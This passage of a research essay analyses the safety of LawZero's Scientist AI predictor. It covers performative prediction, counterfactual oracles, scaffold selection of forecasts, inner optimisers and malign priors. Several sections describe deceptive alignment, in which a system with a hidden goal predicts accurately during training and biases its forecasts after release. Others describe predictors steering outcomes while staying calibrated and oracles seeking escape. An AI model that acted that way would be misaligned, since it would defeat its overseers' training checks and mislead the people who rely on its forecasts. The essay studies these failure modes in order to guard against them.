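Now suppose the objective gives a bonus to predictors whose answers make the company more likely to choose Ashby. If Q earns the bonus, σQ does not, because it pushes the company towards Barton. The two predictors get different scores, so the objective fails the test.

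LawZero requires this property of the objective and the training process, but not of every predictor along the way. A network with random starting weights will probably treat Ashby and Barton differently by accident. The exact posterior does have the property, however, and the proof (Proposition 5.3) takes only a few lines. Write D for the training data and Pₙ for the posterior. Then

Pₙ(σ*y* | σ*x*) = P₀(σ*y* and σ*x* and D) / P₀(σ*x* and D)

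= P₀(σ*y* and σ*x* and σD) / P₀(σ*x* and σD)

= P₀(*y* and *x* and D) / P₀(*x* and D)

= Pₙ(*y* | *x*).

The first line is the definition of conditional probability. The second replaces D with σD, which equals D because relabelling does not change the past. The third holds because relabelling preserves the prior.

So a system that reached the exact posterior could not favour Ashby over Barton. But this depends on the prior, because if the prior favoured Ashby, the posterior could too. A neutral predictor can also be inaccurate, since one that answers 50% to every question is neutral.

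### A walk that follows the forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a number that starts at zero and moves one step right or left at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability of a move to the right. The number then moves right with exactly that probability, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. (The formula in the paper has its inequality the wrong way round, but the discussion assumes this version.)

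Any forecast in this range makes itself true, so accuracy can't determine which one to give. A predictor could therefore steer the number while staying perfectly calibrated. To bring the number to 10, it could announce 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The number would drift right by half a step per move on average, reach 10 after about 20 moves, and stay near it.

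Consequence-invariance excludes this predictor. Consider the relabelling that swaps right and left in every future step, and also swaps each announcement of 75% for one of 25%. It preserves the prior, because the paper assumes a prior under which all announcements are equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore treat a move to the right from 5 like a move to the left from −5:

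Q(right | 5) = Q(left | −5) = 1 − Q(right | −5).

Its probabilities for moving right at 5 and at −5 must add up to 100%, and at zero it must announce 50%. The table compares this with two ways of steering.

| Position | Chance of moving right if the predictor steers towards 10 | Chance of moving right if it steers towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |

A predictor that steers towards 10 lacks this property, because the figures at 5 and −5 add up to 150%. One that steers towards zero has it, and since the number started at zero, a predictor with this property could still resist change. It could also push a positive number towards 10 and a negative one towards −10, but it can't favour 10 over −10.

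The protection is stronger when there are more symmetries. In another example from the paper, the positions form a circle, and a random spin after deployment makes every starting point equally likely. Any rotation of the circle is then an allowed relabelling, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular position.

Real decisions rarely have such neat symmetries. If a regulator has a 60% chance of approving a drug and a 40% chance of rejecting it, no allowed relabelling can swap approval with rejection. Nor can a relabelling change a future fact that past events already determine. Other relabellings may rearrange finer details of the future, but they constrain the predictor only if the system's language can express both the original question and the relabelled one. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and leave it unanalysed. They also acknowledge that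 the property is hard to test from a system's answers alone, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work.

In practice, the informal rule probably provides most of the protection. An auditor can check whether the training code ever receives data about deployment, but listing the symmetries of drug regulation would be much harder. LawZero's safety theorem relies on the absence of such data to argue that nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors.

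### From one predictor to the next

A company will release a predictor, watch what happens, and train another. Bengio and colleagues hold the dataset fixed during each training run. They can add what they later observe of a deployed predictor's effects only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new run. The new predictor learns to explain what happened, and nobody rewards the old one for having caused it.

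New data alone can still create a feedback loop. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a video platform that gives more prominence to videos with longer predicted watch times. Suppose people would watch a video for 4 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of watch time by making the video more prominent. If the first model predicts 4 minutes, people watch for 6. The next model, trained on that result, predicts 6, and people watch for 7. Later predictions approach 8 minutes, where prediction and outcome agree. Half of that time comes from the video's appeal and half from the promotion.

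No model in this series needed a reward for increasing watch time. If promotion worked equally well on all videos, it would not change their ranking. But if people would watch a second video for 3 minutes without promotion, and each predicted minute added 0.7 minutes, its watch time would end up at 10 minutes and overtake the first video's. Repeated retraining can therefore favour the videos that respond most to promotion, even if no model has a goal.

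A partial remedy is to estimate the prediction's influence and correct for it. In Hardt's simplest model, the strength of the influence can be calculated from the change between successive predictions. The predictions for the first video rose by 2 minutes and then by 1, so each predicted minute must add half a minute to the outcome. LawZero's predictor might learn to make this kind of correction, because its design treats released predictions as causes of later events.

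A language model's influence is harder to measure than minutes of video watched. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a model can change which tasks people attempt, within a conversation and from one conversation to the next. So an earlier predictor could affect which questions people ask as well as what happens afterwards. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) points out that developers mostly optimise today's language models for all users collectively, whereas they optimise recommender systems for each user separately. If so, feedback from one widely used model could affect the views of all its users at once.

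Still, plain retraining doesn't select for a more predictable world. Hardt distinguishes a predictor that retraining would leave unchanged from one with the lowest error in the world its own deployment creates. In the video example, retraining stops at 8 minutes because the prediction matches the outcome, not because 8 minutes is especially easy to predict. Searching for the predictor with the lowest error after deployment would bring back the incentive to influence the world.

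A company could easily start such a search without intending to. Suppose it has two predictors for the random walk that do equally well on the fixed dataset. The first always announces 50%, and its expected Brier penalty after deployment is 0.25. The second steers towards 10 by announcing 75% or 25%, and its expected penalty is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19. If the company keeps the one that was more accurate in use, it keeps the one that steers, even though nobody there cares where the number goes. Population-based training did the same thing in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

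Customers can make a similar selection. A drug company that has tried two predictors may prefer the one whose forecasts led to more approvals. If enough companies do the same, the developer will earn more from that predictor and may base its next design on it, even if the developer never looks at approval decisions. LawZero can control its training code but not its customers' reasons for choosing a predictor.

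This kind of selection would be much weaker than in the experiments, where failures became more common as the populations grew and copying became more frequent. If a developer chose one of eight candidates once a year, for example, each choice would supply at most three bits of information, far too little to specify an elaborate plan for gaining influence. But it could be enough to favour a simple tendency, such as giving optimistic forecasts, and the effect could build up over many releases. Starting each run from new random weights would remove what the old network had learned, but selection would still have affected the settings, the prior or the way the developer prepares the data.

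Bengio and colleagues seem to recognise the danger, since they say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future predictors. Taken literally, this requirement is hard to obey, because a developer ought to withdraw a predictor that misled hospitals, and that choice would be based on consequences. Lu and Bengio also propose collecting feedback, incidents and outcomes from deployed AI systems to support "continuing improvement", but they give no rule for keeping those records out of the choice of the next predictor.

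A workable compromise would be to let bad outcomes trigger an investigation but not decide which candidate replaces the old predictor. If the investigation found that the data pipeline had recorded a manufacturer's claim as a fact, the developer could correct that record and retrain. It would then choose among the new candidates using only data that none of them could have influenced, even if customers had preferred a different one. The developer should not keep releasing new versions until the results look good.

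## What happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts?

Even if nobody rewards a predictor for the consequences of its predictions, it still has to return a number, and sometimes that number affects the outcome. Suppose a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the published number is 50% or less, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 20%. If the number is more than 50%, depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 99%.

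In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to a prediction whose announcement changes the probability of what it predicts. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, the word comes from "performative utterance", a term in the philosophy of language for statements such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one. The effect can occur without anyone intending it, as when an app recommends a quiet road and fills it with traffic.

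Let *p* be the announced probability and *f*(*p*) the probability of failure once depositors have read it. A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it stays correct after the announcement. The bank has two fixed points, 20% and 99%. Any other forecast becomes wrong once announced. For example, announcing 40% leads to a 20% chance of failure, and announcing 70% leads to a 99% chance.

Both fixed points are calibrated. If the newspaper announces 20% for each of 100 such banks, about 20 will fail, and if it announces 99%, about 99 will. These outcomes differ by about 79 bank failures, but as with the random walk, calibration doesn't determine which one the predictor helps to bring about.

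The Brier score does distinguish between them, but it favours the collapse. The expected penalty has two parts:

*f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)².

The first part measures how hard the outcome is to predict, and the second is the forecast's error. In the drug example, the first part stayed at 0.214 whatever the forecast. Here the announcement changes both. At a fixed point the error is zero, which leaves *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 for the 20% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Anyone who selected predictors by their realised scores would therefore keep the one whose forecast ruins the bank. An inaccurate announcement of 70% also sets off the run, so its expected penalty is only 0.094, lower than that of the accurate 20% forecast.

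### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert, human or AI, who knows how people will react to a report and gives whichever report earns the highest expected score. The paper counts a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the expert believes after making it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, the researchers found cases where the best report is not a fixed point, even though exactly one fixed point exists. When they drew the function linking reports to the expert's resulting beliefs at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best report strictly between 0% and 100% was almost never a fixed point.

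Suppose a steadier bank has its only fixed point at 30%, and each extra 10 points in the announced chance of failure adds 2 points to the true chance. The honest report of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. A report of 23.3% lowers the true chance to 28.7% and the penalty to about 0.207. The expert gains by understating the risk because this makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by more than the error raises it. If each extra 10 points added 4 points instead, the best report would be 0%, while the true chance of failure would be 18%.

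Oesterheld and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error. Let *L* be the largest effect that one extra point in the announcement can have, which is 0.2 in the first version of the steadier bank. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best report differs from the truth by at most

*L* × |*p* − 50%|.

At 23.3% this gives 5.3 points, exactly the error in the example. If *L* is below 1, dividing the limit on the error by 1 − *L* gives a limit on the distance from the fixed point. With *L* = 0.2, the best report can be at most 10 points from the truth and 12.5 from the fixed point. With *L* = 0.5, the limits rise to 25 and 50 points. In simulations with yes-or-no questions, the worst errors reached these limits for values of *L* up to 0.5. The researchers show that when *L* is 1 or more, no useful limit on the distance from a fixed point holds in general.

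Their bank-run example has a smooth reaction with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09. But a forecast of 100% scores best, because it makes a run 94.6% likely and so has an expected penalty of only 0.054. The researchers also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes. The reported probabilities were, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. These are toy worlds with linear reactions, so the figures are weak evidence about real markets or elections, but they suggest that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived example.

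Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no questions, some rules bring the report that scores best as close to the truth as desired, but the stakes vary enormously between probabilities. A human forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. Where there are several fixed points, such a rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a model that adds audits.

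Plain retraining, as in Hardt's video example, avoids the incentive because it holds outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle at a fixed point. In the smooth bank-run example, a first forecast of 50% falls to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% rises to 90%. The training includes no preference about banks, but the arbitrary starting forecast still determines whether this bank is likely to survive.

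### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to score an AI only on answers that nobody reads. They call the design a counterfactual oracle. After the newspaper's AI produces its forecast, a random draw decides what happens next:

- On perhaps one day in a hundred, the system hides the forecast from everyone. An automatic process waits to see whether the bank fails and then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
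- On every other day, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the newspaper read the forecast and print it.

Printed forecasts are never rewarded, so the AI does best by giving the probability that the bank will fail if nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with a causal diagram in which the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence it. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that the AI would like to escape and could talk its way out. Their design leaves that goal in place but gives the AI nothing to gain from pursuing it.

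A forecast may become wrong once people read it. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company earned 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct for that company. During training, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

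In the bank's case, the error could be disastrous. Suppose a rumour is going round, and the bank will fail with probability 60% if the newspaper prints nothing. The counterfactual oracle answers 60%. The newspaper prints this, depositors panic, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. The forecast caused the panic even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one. For warnings, the same property can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that help us prevent what they predict. If the central bank reads the 60% forecast and rescues the bank, the forecast has served its purpose, even though the rescue made it wrong.

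The method also has practical drawbacks. The AI learns only from hidden forecasts, and some of those may be warnings that somebody needed. The newspaper can't ask a second AI the same question on days when the forecast is hidden, because the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer. Each hidden forecast also has to be scored against a real outcome, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which forecasts are hidden only inside the model that the AI uses for planning, so no real forecast has to go unread.

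Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design restricts an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade people to release it, but the restriction wouldn't protect the bank, since "yes" is enough to start a run.

A simpler option is to ask a predictor how likely the bank is to fail if no forecast appears. This gives the same 60% without a random draw, provided the predictor understands what would happen without a forecast. The newspaper could print the condition beside the figure, but readers might still panic. Withholding a forecast may also affect depositors, who will probably notice if the newspaper prints a figure for every bank each morning and leaves one out.

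### Attaching other conditions

A forecast can also be conditional on what people do in response to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of climate projections, which state the expected temperature for each of several pollution scenarios. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of scenario, announcing it doesn't change the temperature within any scenario, so each scenario has a single correct answer. The condition has to cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. For example, making a forecast about a bank conditional on a central bank loan is not enough if depositors also react to the forecast.

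Scoring these forecasts on what happens can give the forecaster a new incentive to misreport. Suppose a person has two options, which succeed with probability 50% and 25%, and takes the one with the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. One who falsely gives the first option 20% steers the person to the second, where an accurate forecast of 25% has an expected penalty of only about 0.19. The person never tries the first option, so the lie goes undiscovered. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of problem in general, and they suggest two repairs.

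One fix is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person. This removes the reason to recommend the worse option, but it gives the forecaster a stake in outcomes, which a disinterested predictor is supposed to lack. The other fix is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the penalty, so that only the forecaster's error counts. The 20% and 99% forecasts for the first bank would then both have a penalty of zero. For yes-or-no questions, the estimate requires at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, so this method suits forecasts of daily traffic better than forecasts about a single bank.

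*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes another approach, in which predictors compete and one's gain is another's loss. Making the world more predictable would help both competitors equally, so neither would gain from doing it. The method needs at least two capable predictors that don't collude.

LawZero's rule against training on consequences already deals with the incentive, so it doesn't need any of these repairs for that purpose. Its predictor could give conditional forecasts without being rewarded for lying about the option nobody takes. Someone would still have to decide which forecast to release.

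### A released answer as an intervention

In the 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues give this decision to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor. The predictor answers questions such as "How likely is the bank to fail if the system announces 20%?" It has to treat the announcement as an intervention, an action that can change the future but carries no information about the past. It should estimate only what the announcement would cause, including how depositors would react. A depositor who hears that a trusted AI has announced 99% may reasonably infer that the bank's accounts are in a bad state, but the predictor must not infer this from an announcement that the question merely supposes.

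The scaffold can then look for an announcement *q* that satisfies

*q* = Q(fail | do(announce *q*)),

where "do" marks the intervention. This is the fixed-point condition again, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction. For the bank with the rumour, an accurate predictor would give these answers:

| What the system releases | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
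| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% |

The consistent choices are 20% and 99%. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to select the one with less predicted harm, which here is 20%. As a second check, the guardrail compares releasing each prediction with staying silent. Announcing 99% would multiply the odds of failure by 66, while announcing 20% would divide them by 6. This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues note that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis, and the rumour creates such a situation.

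The remedy depends on accurate answers to questions about the system's own influence, but few banks have ever received a forecast from a trusted AI, so there is little data on that influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. It is unclear how well lessons from these would apply to a frightened crowd. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They warn that in the worst case, the people in the data appear to confirm a prediction while the wider population does the opposite.

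### Who is choosing?

The scaffold selects a forecast because of what the forecast will cause, so by the definition in the first section, the scaffold and predictor together are an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may have agency, but they reply that the choice is then explicit and audited. Under Requirement 5.19, this must be true of every selection the scaffold makes. The permitted criteria include how closely a forecast satisfies the consistency condition and the predictor's estimate of the harm it would cause.

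I find this reply persuasive as an answer to the charge of hidden goals. When either of two forecasts would come true if printed, something has to determine which one the newspaper prints. A rule that people can read is better than a score that rewards collapse or an accident of training.

However, the rule can pass an audit even if the estimates it uses are wrong. Suppose the predictor wrongly believes that announcing a 20% chance of failure would lead to a 70% chance. The scaffold would reject 20% as inconsistent and the guardrail would block 99%, so the bank would face the rumour without a forecast, even though all the code had worked as intended. The rule itself can also be bad, even if it is readable. If the code broke ties by choosing the forecast with the lower expected Brier penalty, it would announce the collapse.

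Sometimes neither option is obviously safer. Suppose that forecasting a win for either candidate in an election would persuade enough undecided voters to make the forecast come true. The scaffold can't use an estimate of harm to choose which candidate to name unless someone has decided whose victory counts as harm. LawZero leaves the definition of harm to people and calls it a very difficult normative question. Whoever writes that definition could decide this election, and an audit would reveal that power but wouldn't make it legitimate.

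*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which relates its results to the Scientist AI, proposes returning a set of probabilities instead of one. One version treats all self-fulfilling values equally. This avoids choosing among them, but a voter or depositor would learn much less from the answer. For the bank, such an answer could not favour 20% over 99%, even though nearly everyone would want it to.

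### When no forecast can come true

Sometimes no fixed point exists. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified Covid-19 example. If the forecast puts the probability of many infections above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and the true probability becomes 0%. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the true probability is 100%.

This can happen only if the reaction jumps suddenly. If *f* is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose the government became steadily more likely to act as the forecast rose from 49% to 51%. A forecast of about 50% would then be correct, but something like a coin toss would decide both the policy and the epidemic.

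When no consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release one that is as close to consistent as possible. In the Covid-19 example, the closest forecast is exactly 50%, which is wrong by 50 points and leads to an epidemic. A rule that only minimised error would choose it over 51%, which is wrong by 51 points but prevents the epidemic. The guardrail would not block the 50% forecast if silence also led to an epidemic, because it only checks whether releasing a forecast makes things worse than saying nothing.

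A conditional forecast avoids this problem. The system could report that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements stay true after the government reads them, and the government, rather than the scaffold, decides what to do.

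## Could goals arise inside a predictor by accident?

People can read the scaffold's code, but nobody writes the network inside the predictor. Training shapes it through a huge number of small adjustments, and it might end up pursuing a goal that no training signal rewarded. The network might learn to pursue goals because doing so helps it predict. Its answers might come to serve the aims of the people it predicts. Or the theories it uses to explain its data might include agents who are trying to influence it.

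### Searching for answers and searching for outcomes

Suppose a navigation company trains a predictor on delivery drivers' routes, and one driver is heading to an address that isn't in the data. The predictor can't recall her route, but it could look through the street map for the quickest one, since drivers usually take it. It would then be running a search of its own, although the company only wanted accurate predictions.

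*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap does something useful by keeping water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well, and sometimes it may produce a network that is an optimiser too. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimizer"; a plainer name is an inner optimiser. Its objective can differ from the one used in training. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans often decide not to have children.

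One reason why training might favour a network that searches is variety. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good solution in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training supplies *P* bits in total. If it spends them all on ready-made habits for *N* kinds of task, each task gets *P*/*N* bits. It could instead spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search routine that adds *x* bits to whatever task comes up. Each task then gets

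(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and building a search routine that adds 20 bits to each task uses up 400 of them. With 10 kinds of task, habits alone give each task 100 bits, while the routine and the remaining habits give 600/10 + 20 = 80. With 100 kinds of task, habits alone give 10 bits and the combination gives 26, so adding the search routine works better. This is a toy model, as its authors say, but it suggests that a network that has to answer questions about everything is more likely to need search than one that sorts photographs.

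The other reason is that a program that can solve any maze is shorter than a list of the turns through one large maze. A training method that favors simple networks might therefore produce the general program even if it used only one maze.

LawZero wants its predictor to answer questions in every field, so training should push it strongly towards search. Two features of the design work against this: the predictor keeps no memory between questions, and the Explainer writes out long arguments as statements, which should leave less for the network to work out internally. In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make inner optimisers more likely and limits on computing time to make them less likely.

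This kind of search need not be dangerous. The route finder compares roads on a map and stops when it finds the quickest. A search for an outcome would instead compare the effects of possible announcements. It might find that announcing a traffic jam on the back roads would send the driver down the motorway, where her route is easy to forecast. Both searches could make the forecast more accurate, but only the search for an outcome gives the system a reason to mislead anyone.

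Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2008 that a search for answers could turn into a search for outcomes. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct his argument and try to refute it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). In their reconstruction, good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about next, and the part of the system that decides this has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so this part would try to gain that control.

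Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the system could model its own choices in two ways. In the first model, its choices affect only the calculation that produces the current prediction. In the second, they also affect the outside world, through the computer that runs the calculation. Both models fit all its past experience, because none of its choices has ever visibly affected the world before the calculation finished. The second model needs an extra connection between the choices and the world, so a system that prefers simple explanations should settle on the first. It would then see no point in trying to take control. Cohen and Hutter add that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, so a long campaign for power is a poor way to reach it.

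The reply is convincing for a system that only imitates people, but LawZero's predictor would have to learn much of the extra connection anyway. It has to estimate how depositors would react to a published forecast, so it needs a model of how its answers affect the world. It would then have to learn only a little more to connect its internal choices with those answers. The fixed set of training records is a stronger protection, because searching for useful announcements during training would use computation without ever improving the network's score.

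### Predicting well in order to survive training

An inner optimiser with an unwanted goal might still earn a perfect score in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B. It will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that understood these rules would therefore go to A until training ended. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

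Suppose training happened to produce a predictor with the goal of making a particular company prosper. If it biased its forecasts during training, its error would rise and training would change the predictor. It could instead forecast accurately throughout training and favour the company after release. Its training record would then look the same as that of a predictor with no goals.

Hubinger and colleagues think three conditions are necessary for this. The system must know that training is selecting it and roughly what for, it must expect the threat of modification to end, and it must have a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment to the network. A well-informed predictor would probably meet the first two. In one of the paper's examples, a system that forecasts technology stocks can learn about its own situation from the data it gets on current AI. LawZero has also published its plans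 for training and releasing its predictor.

According to the 2019 paper, a long-term goal is most likely to arise when training rewards planning from one episode to the next. Explaining a fixed set of records doesn't reward such planning, so the risk is lower, but a network could still acquire a long-term goal that its training didn't require.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argued that prediction is the safest training objective they know of for avoiding deception. They reason that a network trained to satisfy human preferences has to store a description of those complicated preferences, while a deceptive network can store a simple goal of its own and infer its trainers' preferences when needed. If this saves 100 bits, and each extra bit halves the chance that training will find a network, the deceptive network starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely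 to be found. But if the task is only to predict the next word, almost all the difficulty lies in understanding the world, which both networks have to do. "Predict accurately" may then be as short as any goal a deceptive network could have, so deception would save no bits.

One complication, according to the 2023 paper, is that a predictive network also has to represent which data it is predicting, such as whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, and extend that description to new situations. A deceptive network could skip this and work out whichever answer would gain it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in the simplest way possible.

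LawZero's objective is probably harder to describe than next-word prediction, because it has to separate "true" from "generally accepted". The advantage of a short objective may therefore be smaller for the Scientist AI than for an ordinary language model. But in the 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues also argue that an inner optimiser could do serious damage only through many coordinated errors, which they say are rare among the networks that training might produce.

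### Predicting an agent without serving it

Now suppose the driver has stolen her van. She tells her dispatcher that she will take the bridge, hoping that the police will wait there while she escapes through the tunnel. A predictor that models her plan correctly gives the bridge a low probability, perhaps 10%. Her aim has affected this answer, since her statement would otherwise have led the predictor to give the bridge a high probability, but the answer doesn't help her escape. If the predictor modeled her plan correctly and still answered 90%, which would help her, her aim would have begun to control the output.

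An ordinary language model could produce the misleading answer without having any goal. If a user asks it to continue her message to the dispatcher, it writes "the bridge", because she would. Her aim determines what the model writes until the message ends.

The pseudonymous writer Janus developed this idea in *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022. According to *janus simulators*, a commentary on the essay, Janus argues that models like GPT are like the laws of physics in a simulation, and are not agents, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions. Those laws govern people as well as rocks but have no goals, even if the people in the simulation have many.

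Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this picture in their 2023 paper, but identify a danger. An exceptionally strong game of chess from 1990 was almost certainly played by humans, while a strong enough game from 2022 was almost certainly played by a machine. A language model makes the same kind of inference about texts. If someone asks it for a brilliant solution to a research problem that no human has solved, it may infer that the author is probably an AI, and perhaps a deceptive one. It would then produce the text it predicts such an AI would write. The model could do this without being very intelligent itself and without having seen a malicious AI in its training data, as long as it can infer that one could exist.

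They illustrate the inference with a small example. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the start instead, it gave a woman's name. This suggests that the model changed its estimate of the author as the text went on. But its developers had trained it to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

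LawZero's predictor would be much less exposed to this danger, because users would ask it whether a statement is true, and contextualization is supposed to separate that question from the question of what someone would say. The danger would return if the scaffold used the predictor to predict what an outstanding researcher or a future AI would write, and then used that prediction.

Cohen and Hutter argue that even a plain imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. An AI that took control and accepted extinction would be imitating humans very badly, which a sufficiently advanced imitator should not do. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite needs a very careful argument.

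A weakness in their argument is that no human has ever had the option. Nobody has succeeded, but that tells us little about what people would do if they could. An imitator might also differ from the person it copies in ways that matter. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that an AI with ordinary human goals could run many copies of itself and exchange information between them much faster than people can. A million perfect imitations of an ambitious person, working together day and night, could achieve things the person never could.

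Michael Cohen co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* is about extinction. An imitator that would never cause extinction could still lie to a regulator, because many people in its position would.

An aim that the network represents could also come to guide its outputs more permanently. To predict a driver's plans, a network needs machinery for planning, and both papers by Hubinger and his co-authors warn that training might reuse this machinery to choose the network's own outputs. The 2023 paper says this is especially likely when developers add training by reward. The network might start by predicting what a very helpful person would write. Training might then discard the rest of its model of that person and keep only the part that plans how to get a good result. The network would then be an agent, though its answers might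 not change at first.

Training on prediction alone gives much less reason for such a change. A network that adopted the driver's aim would predict "the bridge" when she took the tunnel, and training would correct it. Reuse could survive only where the network's new aim still produced accurate answers on the training data, as in the strategy of the robot on the grid.

### Theories that contain hostile agents

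The danger discussed so far comes from a network that fails to meet its training objective. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the objective itself could be the problem. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of assigning probabilities before seeing any data. The prior covers every program that could produce the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length (Xu, 2020, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*).

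Some short programs might describe simple universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants could work out that someone elsewhere is making predictions with a prior of this kind, and that the prior includes programs describing their universe. They might then produce strings of data that match what the predictor has observed. The program describing their universe keeps its weight as long as the data match. At an important moment, they could change the data so that the predictor gives an answer that serves them. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, that answer might lead people to build an AI that takes over the world on the inhabitants' behalf.

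Christiano regards this argument as only possibly correct for the AI that people will actually build, and it does sound far-fetched. It still raises a concern for LawZero, whose 2025 design also uses a prior that favours short descriptions. Past accuracy can't rule out the hostile theory, because that theory and the honest one both fit everything observed so far.

Cohen and Hutter object that the hostile theory is unnecessarily long. The beings have to choose which world to imitate, perhaps by sampling from a range of important worlds they could exploit, and specify where in that world the data come from. A theory that leaves out the beings and samples from the same range directly would explain the data just as well. If the beings add 30 bits to the description, their theory gets about a billionth of the weight of the direct one. Cohen and Hutter add that if the hostile theory were simpler,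 we ought to believe that such beings had produced our own experience.

Others have disagreed about what this last point proves. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that he originally thought reasoning from a prior of this kind was correct. On that view, if the prior gives serious weight to the possibility of such beings, so should we, and there is no attack. He later changed his mind "somewhat".

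People also disagree about whether limits on computing power would rule out hostile theories. A real predictor can only consider theories that it has the computing power to run, and a theory that contains a whole civilisation seems to need a lot of it. A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* agrees that a hostile theory would need a more efficient method of prediction than the system that contains it, but thinks this requirement is easy to meet, because almost every problem can be solved by methods that differ greatly in efficiency.

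Averaging gives a predictor some protection even if hostile theories have a little weight. Suppose that the honest theories put the chance that an action causes harm at 90%, and the hostile theories, with a combined weight *w*, put it at zero. The average is

0.9 × (1 − *w*).

If *w* is 0.1%, the estimate falls only from 90% to 89.9%. It would fall below a guardrail's threshold of 1% only if the hostile theories had almost 99% of the weight. A strange question could increase their weight if its context were much more likely under those theories. Even if it were a thousand times more likely, their weight would rise only from 0.1% to about 50%, and the estimate would still be 45%.

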